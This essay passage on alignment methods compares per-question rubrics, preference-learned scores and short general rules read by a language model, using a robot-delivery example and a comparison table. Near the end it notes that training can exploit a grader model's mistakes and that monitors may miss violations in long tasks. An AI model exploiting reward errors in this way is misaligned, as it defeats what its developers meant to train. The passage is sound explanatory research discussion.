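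A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues explain that the list missed each question's specific requirements and common mistakes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, notes that even where a program can check the final answer, a rubric can also penalise faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right one.

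### Whether a short rule can cover what nobody wrote down

People can read, dispute and correct a written rule, but it leaves out anything its writers didn't think of. A score learned from people's choices may include things they never put into words, but nobody can check this by reading the score. A short, general rule that a language model interprets seems to offer both advantages. On the estate, the rule might be "respect the things that residents look after". The table compares the probable results of using this rule, a narrow rule and a score learned from comparisons.

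| Situation | "Never cross a flower bed" | Score learned from comparisons | General rule, read by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flower bed | Protects it | Protects it if the pairs included crossings | Protects it |
| Vegetable plot | Doesn't apply | Uncertain | Protects it |
| Injured person beyond the bed | Blocks the robot | Blocks the robot unless the pairs included emergencies | Lets the robot cross |
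| Sown strip that looks like bare soil | Doesn't apply | Misses it | Misses it unless the model realises what it is |
| Old lawn that these residents don't mind the robot crossing | Allows it | Allows it if residents judged such trips | May forbid it |

The general rule does best where common knowledge is enough. It doesn't help with noticing, as the sown strip shows. It also can't supply the wishes of particular residents, which may differ from what most people want. Findeis and colleagues found such differences when they extracted principles from two groups in a public data set. One group strongly preferred concise answers, while the other group's principles often favoured more detail. Each group's principles predicted its own choices well but the other group's poorly. Comparisons are still the more direct way to learn about local wishes, even if general norms don't need to be taught.

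Experiments give mixed support to the general rule. Findeis and colleagues cite work by Kundu and colleagues in which models generalised from a principle as broad as "do what's best for humanity". Mu and colleagues object that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful, and they think a deployed chatbot needs much more detailed policies. The poor results of fixed rubrics also count against general criteria, but criteria such as being concise are a weaker test than a rule that tells the model to consider what people would mind.

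A short rule therefore doesn't fully resolve the dilemma. Most of what it leaves out has to come from the model that interprets it, which is a neural network that people can't read either. But they can question it. Before the robot makes its first delivery, the residents could describe fifty situations and ask what the rule requires in each. If the model's answer rules out crossing the lawn, they could add a sentence allowing it, without collecting new comparisons. This checks only how the model interprets the rule when asked. The auditing results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may still miss a violation in the middle of a long task, even with a description of what to look for.

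If developers use the interpreter's judgements as a reward, training can also exploit its mistakes, as with any learned score. The error rate depends heavily on the model used as the interpreter. In tests by Mu and colleagues, graders of four increasing sizes classified 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% of the statements correctly.
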